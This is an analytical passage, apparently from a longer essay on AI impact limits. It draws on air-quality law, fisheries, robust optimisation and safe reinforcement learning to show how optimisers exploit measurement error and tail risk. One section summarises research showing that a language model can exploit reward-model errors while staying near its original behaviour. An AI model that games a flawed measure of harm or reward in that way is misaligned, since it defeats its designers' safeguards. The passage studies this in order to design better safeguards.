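Researchers have measured harm from air pollution at levels below a line that regulators meant to be safe. Fine particles (PM2.5) are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a ceiling on their average concentration over a year, and this ceiling is conservative in the sense that it includes a margin for error. The agency must choose a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Earlier court decisions also forbid it to consider the cost of compliance, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026). For years the ceiling was 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

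Di, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population*, tested whether people were dying from exposure to air pollution below the national standard. They followed everyone aged 65 or over in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, in the continental United States from 2000 to 2012. The data covered about 61 million people, 460 million years of observation and 22.6 million deaths. Most places have no monitoring station, so the researchers trained a neural network on satellite, weather and land-use data and readings from 1,928 particle monitors to estimate concentrations in each one-kilometre square. They assigned each person the annual average for their postal code. Then they compared death rates at different exposures, adjusting for age, sex, race, ozone, eligibility for Medicaid (a sign of low income) and 15 characteristics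 of the area.

Across the whole population, an increase of 10 micrograms in PM2.5 was associated with a 7.3% higher risk of death. When Di and colleagues looked only at years when a person's exposure was below 12 micrograms and ozone was also low, the figure was 13.6% (95% confidence interval 13.1% to 14.1%). Each extra microgram was therefore associated with a larger increase in risk below the standard than over the full range. The relationship was almost linear, with no sign of a safe threshold down to about 5 micrograms. For Black beneficiaries, the estimated effect over the full range was three times that for the whole population.

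Even small percentages amount to many deaths in a population this large. About 11.9 million of the deaths occurred among people whose exposure was below 12 micrograms that year, in areas that averaged 9.6. If the association is causal, lowering that average to 5 would have avoided about 5.7% of those deaths, or roughly 680,000 over 13 years, all among people whose exposure was below the official line. This estimate is rough because it assigns everyone the average exposure.

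Di and colleagues did not run an experiment, so the link they found may not be causal. Medicare records don't include smoking, weight or exact income, and places with dirtier air may differ in all three. In a survey of about 57,000 beneficiaries, the researchers found no significant link between particle levels and either smoking or income. Deryugina, Miller and colleagues (2016) avoided much of the problem by using changes in local wind direction, which alter the air people breathe but not their habits or wages. They estimated that short-term exposure raises deaths among older Americans. Because they studied brief rises in pollution, their result supports a causal link but doesn't establish how strong it is over years of low exposure.

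Later studies of larger populations support the same conclusion. Wei, Yazdi and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating causal dose-response relations between air pollutants and mortality*, extended the Medicare data to 74.5 million people and used methods meant to come closer to a causal estimate. The review *Particulate matter air pollution* reports that separate studies in the United States, Canada and Europe all found an association between fine particles and deaths down to the lowest level observed, 4 micrograms.

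The evidence is weakest at the bottom of the range. In *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, Hess and Chan (2025) looked at the tenth of beneficiaries with the cleanest air, no more than 4.68 micrograms. They found a clear link between PM2.5 and deaths only among Native Americans, who breathed the cleanest air of any group. In their follow-up, *Untangling Impacts of Socioeconomic Position, Chronic Disease, and Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure* (2026), that link shrank once they adjusted for where people lived, local poverty and existing illness. Most of the shrinkage came from adjusting for state of residence. The association at those levels may partly reflect where Native American beneficiaries live and how ill they already are.

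Their 2025 paper also found no association when they combined all ten exposure groups. But they matched people who died with people from the same exposure group, so they never compared clean areas with dirty ones, and the test had little power to detect the pattern Di and colleagues reported. The doubts are serious below about 5 micrograms and much less so between 5 and 12.

The EPA kept the standard at 12 micrograms in 2020, when its scientific advisers were divided. It lowered the standard to 9 in 2024, after the advisers agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. By the low-exposure estimate of Di and colleagues, breathing air at 12 micrograms rather than 9 raises a person's risk of death by about 4%. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked the appeals court to strike down its own rule, but as Vargas recounts, the court upheld it in June 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce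 (2026), other business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision.

### Rules against using up clean air

A US court has also ruled against letting clean air deteriorate to the legal limit. Under an EPA regulation from the early 1970s, the plans of states with clean air only had to keep pollution from rising above the federal standard. A state could let its cleanest air deteriorate until it was barely legal. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held this regulation invalid. Congress had written that the Clean Air Act was meant to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, and the judge took this to include air that was already better than the standard required. He added that once the authorities allowed clean air to deteriorate, some of the damage could be irreversible.

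The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1973, which left the ruling in place, and the EPA wrote new rules the following year. Under those rules, as *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) describes them, each clean region belonged to one of three classes. All began in Class II, where sulphur dioxide and particle pollution could rise only by specified amounts, called increments. Congress put a modified version into the Act in 1977. Its first stated purpose, in the U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality* (2013), is to protect people from harmful pollution "notwithstanding attainment and maintenance of all national ambient air quality standards".

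Suppose the standard is 9 micrograms, a valley's air is at 4, and the permitted increment is 1. The standard alone would let new factories add 5 micrograms, but the increment restricts them to 1. The increment is still a hard limit, and factories may use all of it, but doing so causes much less harm than adding 5 would. Designers of an AI system could copy this by adding a second, much lower cap on how far the system may worsen any one thing that is currently in good condition.

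### How far the comparison goes

The EPA tried to set the air standard at a level that protects health, not one that only prevents catastrophe, and researchers still found deaths below it. Designers who forbid only catastrophe set their line far higher, so they have even less reason to expect the harm below it to be negligible. The kind of harm also differs, since fine particles slightly raise the risk of death for millions of people over many years, whereas a system that runs up to its limit may do one large piece of damage in a day. The health studies are evidence that a great deal of harm can occur below a legal limit, but not that anyone pushed pollution towards the limit. The deterioration rules are closer to being evidence of that, but the court acted on what the regulation allowed and didn't need proof that states would use the whole allowance.

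The comparison also offers some support for a catastrophe-only limit, because other means did reduce the lesser harm. Scientists measured it, the EPA lowered the ceiling, and courts enforced the law when the agency resisted. This was possible because the United States had nearly two thousand particle monitors, a record of almost every death among older people, and a statute that let citizens sue. But it took years. Di and colleagues published in 2017, the EPA lowered the ceiling in 2024, and in July 2026 a federal court gave the agency until February 2027 to name the areas that violate it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). Anyone who relies on correction to handle the harm an AI system does below its limit would need the equivalent of those monitors and records before the system starts work, and a much faster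 way to act on them.

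## When the line or the measurement is wrong

In the four-plan example, the catastrophe line was at exactly 100 units of harm and the impact measure returned the true harm of every plan. Real designers would have only an estimate of the line and an imperfect measure. If either is wrong, a system can stay within its limit and still cause a catastrophe.

### A line known only roughly

Suppose the best estimate of the line is still 100, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 20. The true line then has about a two in three chance of being between 80 and 120. Plan C does 95 units of harm, which is a quarter of a standard deviation below the estimate, so it has about a 40% chance of being over the true line. If the designers lower the limit to 60 and the system does the full 60 units of harm, that chance falls to about 2.3%.

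A standard deviation of 20 may be too small. Nobody can find the line by experiment, since that would mean crossing it, and an estimate based on theory might be accurate only to within a factor of two. The last column of the table assumes a two in three chance that the true line is between 50 and 200.

| Plan | Harm | Chance of being over the line (standard deviation of 20) | Chance of being over the line (factor of two) |
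|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 130,000 |
| B | 30 | 1 in 4,300 | 4% |
| A plan at a limit of 60 | 60 | 2.3% | 23% |
| C | 95 | 40% | 47% |

With a standard deviation of 20, plan B is hardly affected, because the designers would have to be wrong by three and a half standard deviations before B became a catastrophe. A badly placed limit would therefore pose little danger if the system happened to prefer gentle plans. The error becomes dangerous when the system runs up to the limit, since even a small error can then put the chosen plan on the wrong side of the line. For a system that uses its whole allowance, designers who wanted the chance of catastrophe to be no more than one in a million would have to set the limit at about 5, which would leave only plan A.

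An error in the line is at least the same for every plan, so a system can't exploit it by searching among plans. The impact measure's error can vary between plans, though, so a search can find plans whose impact is understated.

### How a search uses up a margin

Suppose the measure understates the harm of each plan by a random amount e, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When e is negative, the measure overstates the harm. The system has n plans that do similar harm, and we want to know how large the biggest understatement among them is likely to be.

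1. For a single plan, the chance that e is greater than t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²).
2. Among n plans, the expected number with an understatement greater than t is therefore at most n·exp(−t²/2σ²).
3. This number falls to one when t = σ√(2 ln n). Understatements much larger than that are unlikely to exist anywhere in the set.

A system that picks the most understated plan can thus exceed its limit by up to about σ√(2 ln n), which is 3.7σ for a thousand plans and 5.3σ for a million. If the errors are independent, the largest understatement averages a little less, at 3.2σ and 4.9σ. If similar plans share errors, the average is lower still, because the search has fewer distinct errors to choose from.

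When more output brings more harm, a system that prefers output will favor plans whose harm is understated, even if it isn't looking for them. Suppose the limit is 60, σ is 10, and the most productive plans all do 90 units of harm. Each of these plans has a 0.13% chance of a reading of 60 or less. If there are a thousand of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. The system will choose a plan that gets through, because it has the highest output of any plan the rule permits. Its true harm is 90, so with a standard deviation of 20 in the line, it has a 31% chance of being a catastrophe, compared with the 2.3% the designers expected when they chose a limit of 60.

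Although √(2 ln n) grows very slowly, designers can require a large margin because the number of possible plans grows very quickly. A defender of margins can point out that going from a million plans to a billion adds only 1.2σ, but a plan made up of d yes-or-no choices is one of 2^d plans. For that many, the formula gives 1.18σ√d, or about 12σ for a hundred choices. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, describe similar growth in standard statistical methods. A margin that has to be valid for every possible solution at once grows with the number of decision variables, and in one common method the growth is proportional to √d. They suggest using part of the data to produce a short list of candidate solutions and the rest to check only those candidates.

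Engineers have seen the selection effect in practice. They often can't write down a constraint exactly, so they train a model to predict whether a design meets it, then use an optimiser to find the cheapest design predicted to meet it. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, tested this on a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the Hanoi water network, where a bad choice of pipes can leave a junction without enough pressure. They added a margin using a standard method called split conformal prediction. This method compares predictions with the truth on random test cases and makes the margin just large enough to cover a chosen share of the errors, in this case 90%.

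The margin worked for random designs, covering between 89% and 94% of them. It did almost nothing for the designs that the optimiser chose:

| Problem | Chosen designs that broke the constraint, no margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 30 further runs on the reactor and the plant, the share of chosen designs that the margin covered fell as low as 17%. Thind and colleagues also checked random designs that the optimiser had not picked but that were just as close to the edge of what the model allowed. In almost every run, the margin covered a larger share of these, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so being near the edge explains only part of the failure. When the researchers added a penalty that pulled the optimiser well inside the constraint, coverage returned to 100% in 28 of the 30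 runs.

They also tried a larger margin, meant to cover 99% of random designs. When the model was a simple formula, this margin finally protected the chosen designs, but it made them 20% to 26% worse by the optimiser's own objective. When the model was a neural network, the margin was still too small. Thind and colleagues prove that there is no general way to convert protection for random designs into protection for the designs an optimiser chooses. For any level of coverage on random designs, they can construct a problem in which the optimiser's choices fail at any rate from 0% to 100%.

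### Errors with heavy tails

The slow growth of √(2 ln n) depends on normal errors, which have light tails, so very large errors are extremely rare. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, recommend a margin of 5.24 standard deviations for a chance of failure below one in a million. They say this is justified only if there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and have a known light-tailed distribution. That margin makes one random plan extremely safe, but a search over a million plans can use up about the same amount, 5.3σ, because both figures come from setting exp(−t²/2σ²) to about one in a million.

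Large understatements are much more likely if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose that for large t the chance of an understatement greater than t is (s/t)³, where s sets the scale of the errors. Among n plans, the expected number with an understatement that large is then n(s/t)³, which falls to one at t = s·n^(1/3).

| Plans searched | Largest likely understatement, normal errors | Largest likely understatement, heavy-tailed errors |
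|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0σ | 4.6s |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 10s |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 100s |

An impact measure could well have errors like these. It might be accurate to within a few units for almost every plan but miss nearly all the harm of a few plans, as empowerment does with the button that cuts power to a million houses. Designers who test the measure on a few hundred ordinary plans would probably see only the small errors.

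Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result about language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often train language models to score well on a reward model, which is trained to imitate human ratings. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they penalise it for behaving differently from its original version. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Catastrophic Goodhart* writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error.

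They consider a model that behaves almost exactly like the original but, with a small probability c/t, gives a response with a reward of about t. This raises the average reward by about c. If the original model gives such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln((c/t)/q). For c = 1 and t = 1,000, a light tail of q = e^(−t) gives a divergence of about 0.99, which is a substantial penalty, while a heavy tail of q = 1/t³ gives about 0.014. As t increases, the divergence in the heavy-tailed case shrinks towards zero, but the average reward still rises by about c.

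This construction proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true value has a light tail, some of these models are no more useful than the original. Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result for the case where the error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper bound. In that case, as the penalty weakens, the true value achieved by the best model under that penalty grows without limit.

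The theorem covers rewards with a KL penalty, not limits on impact. It shows that bad models with a small penalty exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Because random sampling is an inefficient way to study the extreme tail, they also searched for high-reward text. Relying on a margin around an impact measure raises the same problem, because ordinary testing is least likely to find the errors that matter most.

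### Ninety linear programs

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested how often a small error in the data ruins an optimal solution, using 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard library of linear programs. In a linear program, the goal is to find the quantities that minimise a cost while satisfying linear constraints, for example the cheapest mix of raw materials that meets a recipe's requirements. An optimal solution is usually exactly at the limit of several constraints. Many of the coefficients, such as 8.598819, looked like measurements that nobody could have made to seven digits. They changed these coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the original solution still satisfied the constraints.

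In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution now broke some constraint by more than 50% of its required value, and in 6 of them by more than 100%. One constraint in a problem called PILOT4 shows how an error that small can do so much damage. It requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, one term adds about 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, leaving exactly what the constraint requires. If the coefficients of those seven terms are all wrong by 0.1% in the worst direction, the sum drops by 105, which is about four and a half times the requirement. (The 2002 article gives the change as 0.01%, but the arithmetic requires 0.1%.)

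The study's other finding supports using margins. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved the fragile problems again, requiring every constraint to hold for all errors up to a chosen size. Protection against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) says the protected solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality". They report the same pattern for a frame of thin bars designed to carry one particular load. A stray load only 1% as large could bend the original design 17 times as much as the main load did. A protected design withstood stray loads 10% as large as the main load and was only 0.2% less rigid under the main load.

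Roos and den Hertog (2018) cite less favourable figures in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*. When the errors can be as large as 1%, the original solution severely breaks a constraint in 27 of the 90 problems, and some of the protected solutions are up to 10% worse. In 5 of the 61 problems in which Roos and den Hertog varied the required values, no solution could satisfy every constraint under every possible error.

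Most of the loss in the objective comes from the last part of the protection. In 47 of those 61 problems, Roos and den Hertog could remove more than 90% of the expected violation, under the worst distribution of errors they allowed, by accepting an objective 1% worse. In two other problems, a loss of 0.1% removed more than 80% of it, while full protection worsened the objective by 2.9% in one and 5.1% in the other. This helps designers who can tolerate a small violation, but it helps less when the constraint is meant to exclude a catastrophe, because they would then want full protection despite the larger loss.

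The 90 problems are good evidence that optimal solutions are fragile and that a small margin can fix this without making the solution much worse. But this works only if there are good solutions just inside the limit. A linear program can usually find some, because it can adjust each quantity by a small amount. In the four-plan example, the next plan below C is B, which produces 22% less. The errors in the study were also at most 1%, and after decades of experience engineers know roughly how accurate their coefficients are, whereas an estimate of a catastrophe line might be wrong by 20% or by a factor of two.

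### Catch limits in US fisheries

Fishery managers in the United States set margins below an uncertain line every year. For each stock, biologists estimate an overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing at the rate expected to give the largest sustainable yield in the long run. Because the estimate is uncertain, scientific advisers set a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch, and the annual catch limit may not exceed it. Because managers can't fully control how much boats catch, they can also aim for a target below the annual limit.

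Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008) proposed setting the buffer according to a chosen level of risk, using gag, a grouper found off the southeastern United States, as an example. Managers decide what probability of overfishing they will accept, then calculate the catch that gives it. On the west coast, the Pacific Fishery Management Council uses a version of this method in which P* is the chance that the acceptable catch is higher than the true overfishing limit. A P* of 50% means no buffer.

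The calculation is short if the errors are proportional, so that the logarithm of the true limit is normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate with standard deviation σ. Let z be the point on the standard normal curve that has a share P* of the curve below it. For a P* of 10%, z is −1.28. Then

acceptable catch = estimated limit × exp(zσ)

For an estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes, this gives:

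| Chance of overfishing accepted (P*) | Catch if σ = 0.4 | Catch if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| 40% | 904 tonnes | 817 tonnes |
| 25% | 764 tonnes | 583 tonnes |
| 10% | 599 tonnes | 359 tonnes |
| 1% | 394 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 149 tonnes | 22 tonnes |

P* is the risk of overfishing if the fleet catches everything it is allowed to, so the method assumes that people will fish up to the limit. For the same P*, a fishery with poor data gets a lower catch limit, which gives it a reason to improve its surveys, since better data can raise the limit. However, P* is only a probability, and *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* warns that the choice of P* alone doesn't tell managers about all the risks of a catch rule. Two stocks could have the same 25% chance of overfishing even if a mistake would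 reduce one slightly and ruin the other.

Buffers of this kind seem to work reasonably well. In simulations, *An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules* (Wiedenmann, Wilberg and colleagues, 2016) found that modest buffers were generally effective at limiting overfishing, and that larger ones left more fish in the sea on average. At the end of 2023, 94% of stocks were not subject to overfishing, according to NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency in charge. The 21 that were subject to it were the fewest on record. Another 47 stocks were overfished, meaning that the population was already too small, often because of catches years earlier. The next annual report, *Status of Stocks 2024*, records a slight increase in the number subject to overfishing and a significant fall in the number overfished. It also reports that 51 stocks have recovered since 2000.

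NRDC's *By the Numbers*, a review by an environmental group, notes that overfishing continued in 6% of the stocks whose status was known, despite a legal duty to prevent it, with little progress in a decade. Lane snapper in the Gulf of Mexico was on the official overfishing list because boats had caught more than they were allowed to, which no estimate of the line could have prevented. Biologists knew whether overfishing was happening for only 72% of stocks. The list also depends on the same kind of stock assessment as the limits do, so it can miss an error that biologists haven't noticed.

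Fisheries are a good precedent for setting a margin openly from a stated risk, but fishery managers have an easier task for two reasons. A fleet can't search through a million stock assessments for the one that most overstates the number of fish, so there is little selection effect. And a depleted stock can often recover, which is why a risk of 25% or even 40% may be reasonable. If overfishing a stock once meant losing every fishery for good, managers would want a P* near the bottom of the table and would have to forbid most of the catch.

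### Margins sized from measured error

Designers of AI systems could derive their margins from theory instead. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots under a limit on expected cost and proved that a single training update can overshoot it by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². δ caps the size of the update, γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before, and ε is the most that the new behaviour changes expected cost in any one situation. With typical values such as δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 1,400ε. Subtracting a margin that large from the limit would usually leave nothing.

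Recent methods measure the errors and set the margin accordingly. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) do this in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* for a vehicle that has to avoid obstacles but can only estimate its own position. They record test runs in which the true position is known, take the largest error in each run, and choose a distance at least as large as, say, 90% of these errors. The controller then treats every obstacle as if it were larger by that distance, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between measurements.

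This works even if the errors aren't normally distributed, but the test runs and the real run must be exchangeable, which roughly means that the real run could just as well have been one of the tests. The margin affects how the vehicle moves, so the tests have to use a controller that behaves like the final one. Someone must also know the vehicle's true position during testing. For an impact measure, the equivalent would be a set of plans whose true harm the designers know, including the kind of plans the system will choose once it is optimising hard.

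Thind and colleagues address this last requirement and the selection effect by letting the optimiser choose designs and then calibrating the margin on its choices. They fix a candidate margin, give the optimiser 300 new problems, and count how many of the chosen designs break the true constraint. If no more than 19 do, they certify that the failure rate is at most 12%. They checked 30 margins on further problems. The 22 certified margins had failure rates of 5% or less, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

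The certificate applies only to problems drawn from the same distribution and to the same optimiser, so a more capable optimiser would need a new one. It also requires checking whether each chosen design really breaks the constraint, which took 1,800 simulator runs for one margin. A 12% failure rate is far too high for catastrophes, and certifying a lower rate takes many more checks. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, designers would have to check about three million choices and find no failures. The simulator would also have to model catastrophes accurately, and the system could exploit any errors in it.

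In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy already known to be safe and cap how many times more likely any action can be under a new policy than under the safe one. If the safe policy takes a harmful action once in 10,000 cases and the cap is five, the new policy may take it at most five times in 10,000. They try low caps first and raise them only while the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, stays within the tolerance the user has set. They warn against estimating the risk of many new policies and choosing the boldest one that looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk has been underestimated.

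This resembles Turner's advice to start near zero and stop early, but adds a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers average loss, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. It also assumes that a safe policy exists and that the world responds to actions as it did when the data were collected. Neither assumption is certain for a system that does things nobody has done before.

A margin can also be adjusted automatically during use. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a scheme that widens the margin after each violation of a safety constraint and narrows it slightly after each safe step. If the target is one violation in 20 steps, a violation widens the margin 19 times as much as a safe step narrows it, so the margin settles where violations occur at about the target rate. The designers don't need to know the distribution of errors in advance, because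 the scheme uses the violations to adjust the margin. A limit on catastrophe can't work this way, since the first violation is the event it exists to prevent. Designers could apply the scheme to a lower line, such as a level of damage that people can repair, but they would be relying on small accidents to estimate how likely large ones are.

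## When a plan's average is safe but its worst cases are not

Even if the catastrophe line is at exactly 100 and the impact measure is accurate, a limit on expected harm can permit a plan that sometimes causes a catastrophe, such as the earlier lottery over plans C and D. Plan E, a simpler example, does 50 units of harm with probability 0.9 and 500 units with probability 0.1. Its expected harm is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500 = 95, the same as plan C's, although the harm it actually does is never close to 95. C always stays below the line, but E crosses it one time in ten.

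### Limits on the mean, the probability and the tail

Write H for the harm that a plan turns out to do. Designers can limit at least three different quantities:

- Mean limit: the average harm is at most R, or E[H] ≤ R.
- Probability limit: the chance of doing more than R is at most ε, or P(H > R) ≤ ε.
- CVaR limit: the average harm in the worst share α of cases is at most R.

Engineers call a probability limit a chance constraint, and bankers call it a limit on value at risk (VaR). Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, calculate conditional value at risk (CVaR) as the minimum of ν + E[max(H − ν, 0)]/α over all numbers ν. For plan E and the worst 10% of cases (α = 0.1), ν = 50 gives 50 + (0.1 × 450)/0.1 = 500, and no other ν gives less.

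The table adds two more uncertain plans. In it, R is 100, the probability limit allows a 5% chance of exceeding R, and the CVaR limit covers the worst 10% of cases.

| Plan | Possible harm | Mean | Chance of more than 100 | CVaR | Limits that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95 always | 95 | 0% | 95 | All three |
| E | 50 (90%) or 500 (10%) | 95 | 10% | 500 | Mean only |
| F | 50 (96%) or 50,000 (4%) | 2,048 | 4% | 20,030 | Probability only |
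| G | 50 (99%) or 500 (1%) | 54.5 | 1% | 95 | All three |

The CVaR limit is the only one that rejects both E and F, but it permits G, which causes a catastrophe one time in a hundred. CVaR is still an average, though only over the worst tenth of cases. Within that tenth, G does 500 units of harm a tenth of the time and 50 otherwise, just as E does over all cases. To reject G, the designers would have to average over a smaller share, such as the worst 1%, where G averages 500 units.

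Since harm can't be negative, limiting mean harm to R keeps the chance of reaching a higher line L at or below R/L. Limiting CVaR, the mean harm in the worst fraction α of outcomes, to R keeps that chance at or below αR/L. If L is 100 and R is lowered to 10, the chance is at most 10% under the mean limit and at most 1% under a CVaR limit on the worst tenth. A conservative limit therefore gives some protection against bad luck even if it applies only to the mean. But the designers would have to lower the mean limit to 0.0001 to guarantee a chance of at most one in a million.

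### What a probability limit leaves out

Like P* in fisheries, a probability limit doesn't depend on how large an excess is, so it would still permit F if the worst outcome were 50 million units of harm. A system that maximises output under this rule can also choose which catastrophes to leave possible. Suppose a factory has a 4% chance of a fire that does 150 units of harm and a separate 4% chance of a chemical leak that does 50,000. Preventing the fire reduces output by 5 units, and preventing the leak reduces it by 20. If the two can't happen at once, the total chance of a catastrophe is 8%, so the system has to prevent one of them, and it prevents the fire because that reduces output less.

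Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, prove a similar result for investors. Their investor dislikes risk and wants to be as well off as possible at a certain date, but must limit the chance of finishing below a floor to 1%, for example. In good markets, the investor behaves like one with no limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly 1%, the investor buys no protection because those losses are the most expensive to insure.

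Paying for protection in moderately bad markets also leaves the investor with less wealth in the worst ones. Losses there are larger than with no limit, by 1% to 10% in the cases Basak and Shapiro calculate. They also find that an investor with a limit on the expected size of losses below the floor loses less in the worst markets than one with no limit. In many realistic cases, the investor with a probability limit loses two to ten times as much in those markets as the one with a limit on expected losses.

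The probability limit can even encourage gambling. When the market has fallen and the investor might not finish above the floor, the best strategy is to hold more shares than an investor with no limit would, to try to get back above the floor. An AI system that is about to break a probability limit could have the same incentive.

These results come from a model in which prices move smoothly and the investor can insure against any event. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps and finds that they move the investor towards insuring against all losses, which reduces the problem. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the probability limit. Basak and Shapiro find that investors under such a limit make prices more volatile when the market is down. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot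 and Kouwenberg, uses a related model and finds that these investors tend to reduce volatility.

A probability limit makes sense when every failure is about equally bad. Chow and colleagues recommend it when failure is a well-defined state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. If the catastrophe line marked human extinction, no outcome beyond it could be much worse than another, so only the chance of crossing it would matter. The limit is much less suitable if the line is a billion dollars of damage, because losses above that can differ enormously.

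### Simulated robots with safe averages

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the gap between the mean and the worst cases for standard safe-learning algorithms. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for progress and incurs a cost at each time step where it breaks a safety rule, for example by entering a hazardous area. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. All five algorithms they tested try to keep the mean cost within this budget. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy 100 times on new layouts and averaged the cost of the ten worst runs.

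| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Worst-10% cost | Worst-10% cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
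| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The average cost of the worst 10% of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine rows the mean cost was also over the budget, so anyone who checked the mean would have rejected those policies. The exception is CPO (constrained policy optimization, from Achiam and colleagues). Its mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Those runs produced about 73% of the total cost, and the other nine tenths averaged less than 6.

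A later experiment, in which the robot has to push an object (PointPush1), produced two more cases like this. One algorithm had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-10% cost of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from a tenth of its runs. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean of 8 and a worst-10% cost of 76. Both earned almost no reward, and CPO earned only about a ninth of what the best algorithms did on PointGoal1. These policies show that a safe mean can coexist with a dangerous tail, but they performed their tasks too poorly to be worth using.

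In a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, another policy stayed within the budget in 94 of 100 runs. It would have met a limit that allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the budget, even though its worst-10% cost was 116.

### Tighter constraints in navigation and locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst runs within the budget on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs. They tested four kinds of constraint:

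- The robot learns to predict which situations lead to a violation. It pursues reward where it expects to stay safe and tries to minimise violations elsewhere.
- The robot can see how much of its budget is left, and it receives a penalty instead of reward once the budget is gone.
- The algorithm sets the penalty for cost according to the tail of recent training runs, not their mean.
- The algorithm predicts a whole range of future costs for each action and penalises the upper part of that range.

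All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst-10% cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where the researchers tested only the last two kinds, the worst-10% cost stayed between 200 and 420, and there was almost no reward.

The results were much better in locomotion, where a simulated body has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 3,146 with a worst-10% cost of 581. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, got a reward of 2,868 with a worst-10% cost of zero. Its worst-10% cost stayed within the budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

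A lower limit on the mean cost also controlled the worst cases in some environments. Training SAC-Lagrangian to aim for a mean cost of 10 instead of 25 produced a HalfCheetah policy with a safe tail and a reward of 1,693. On Hopper, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian produced safe tails with a target of 5. However, none of the targets tested made PPO-Lagrangian safe on HalfCheetah, and each setting had only one training run.

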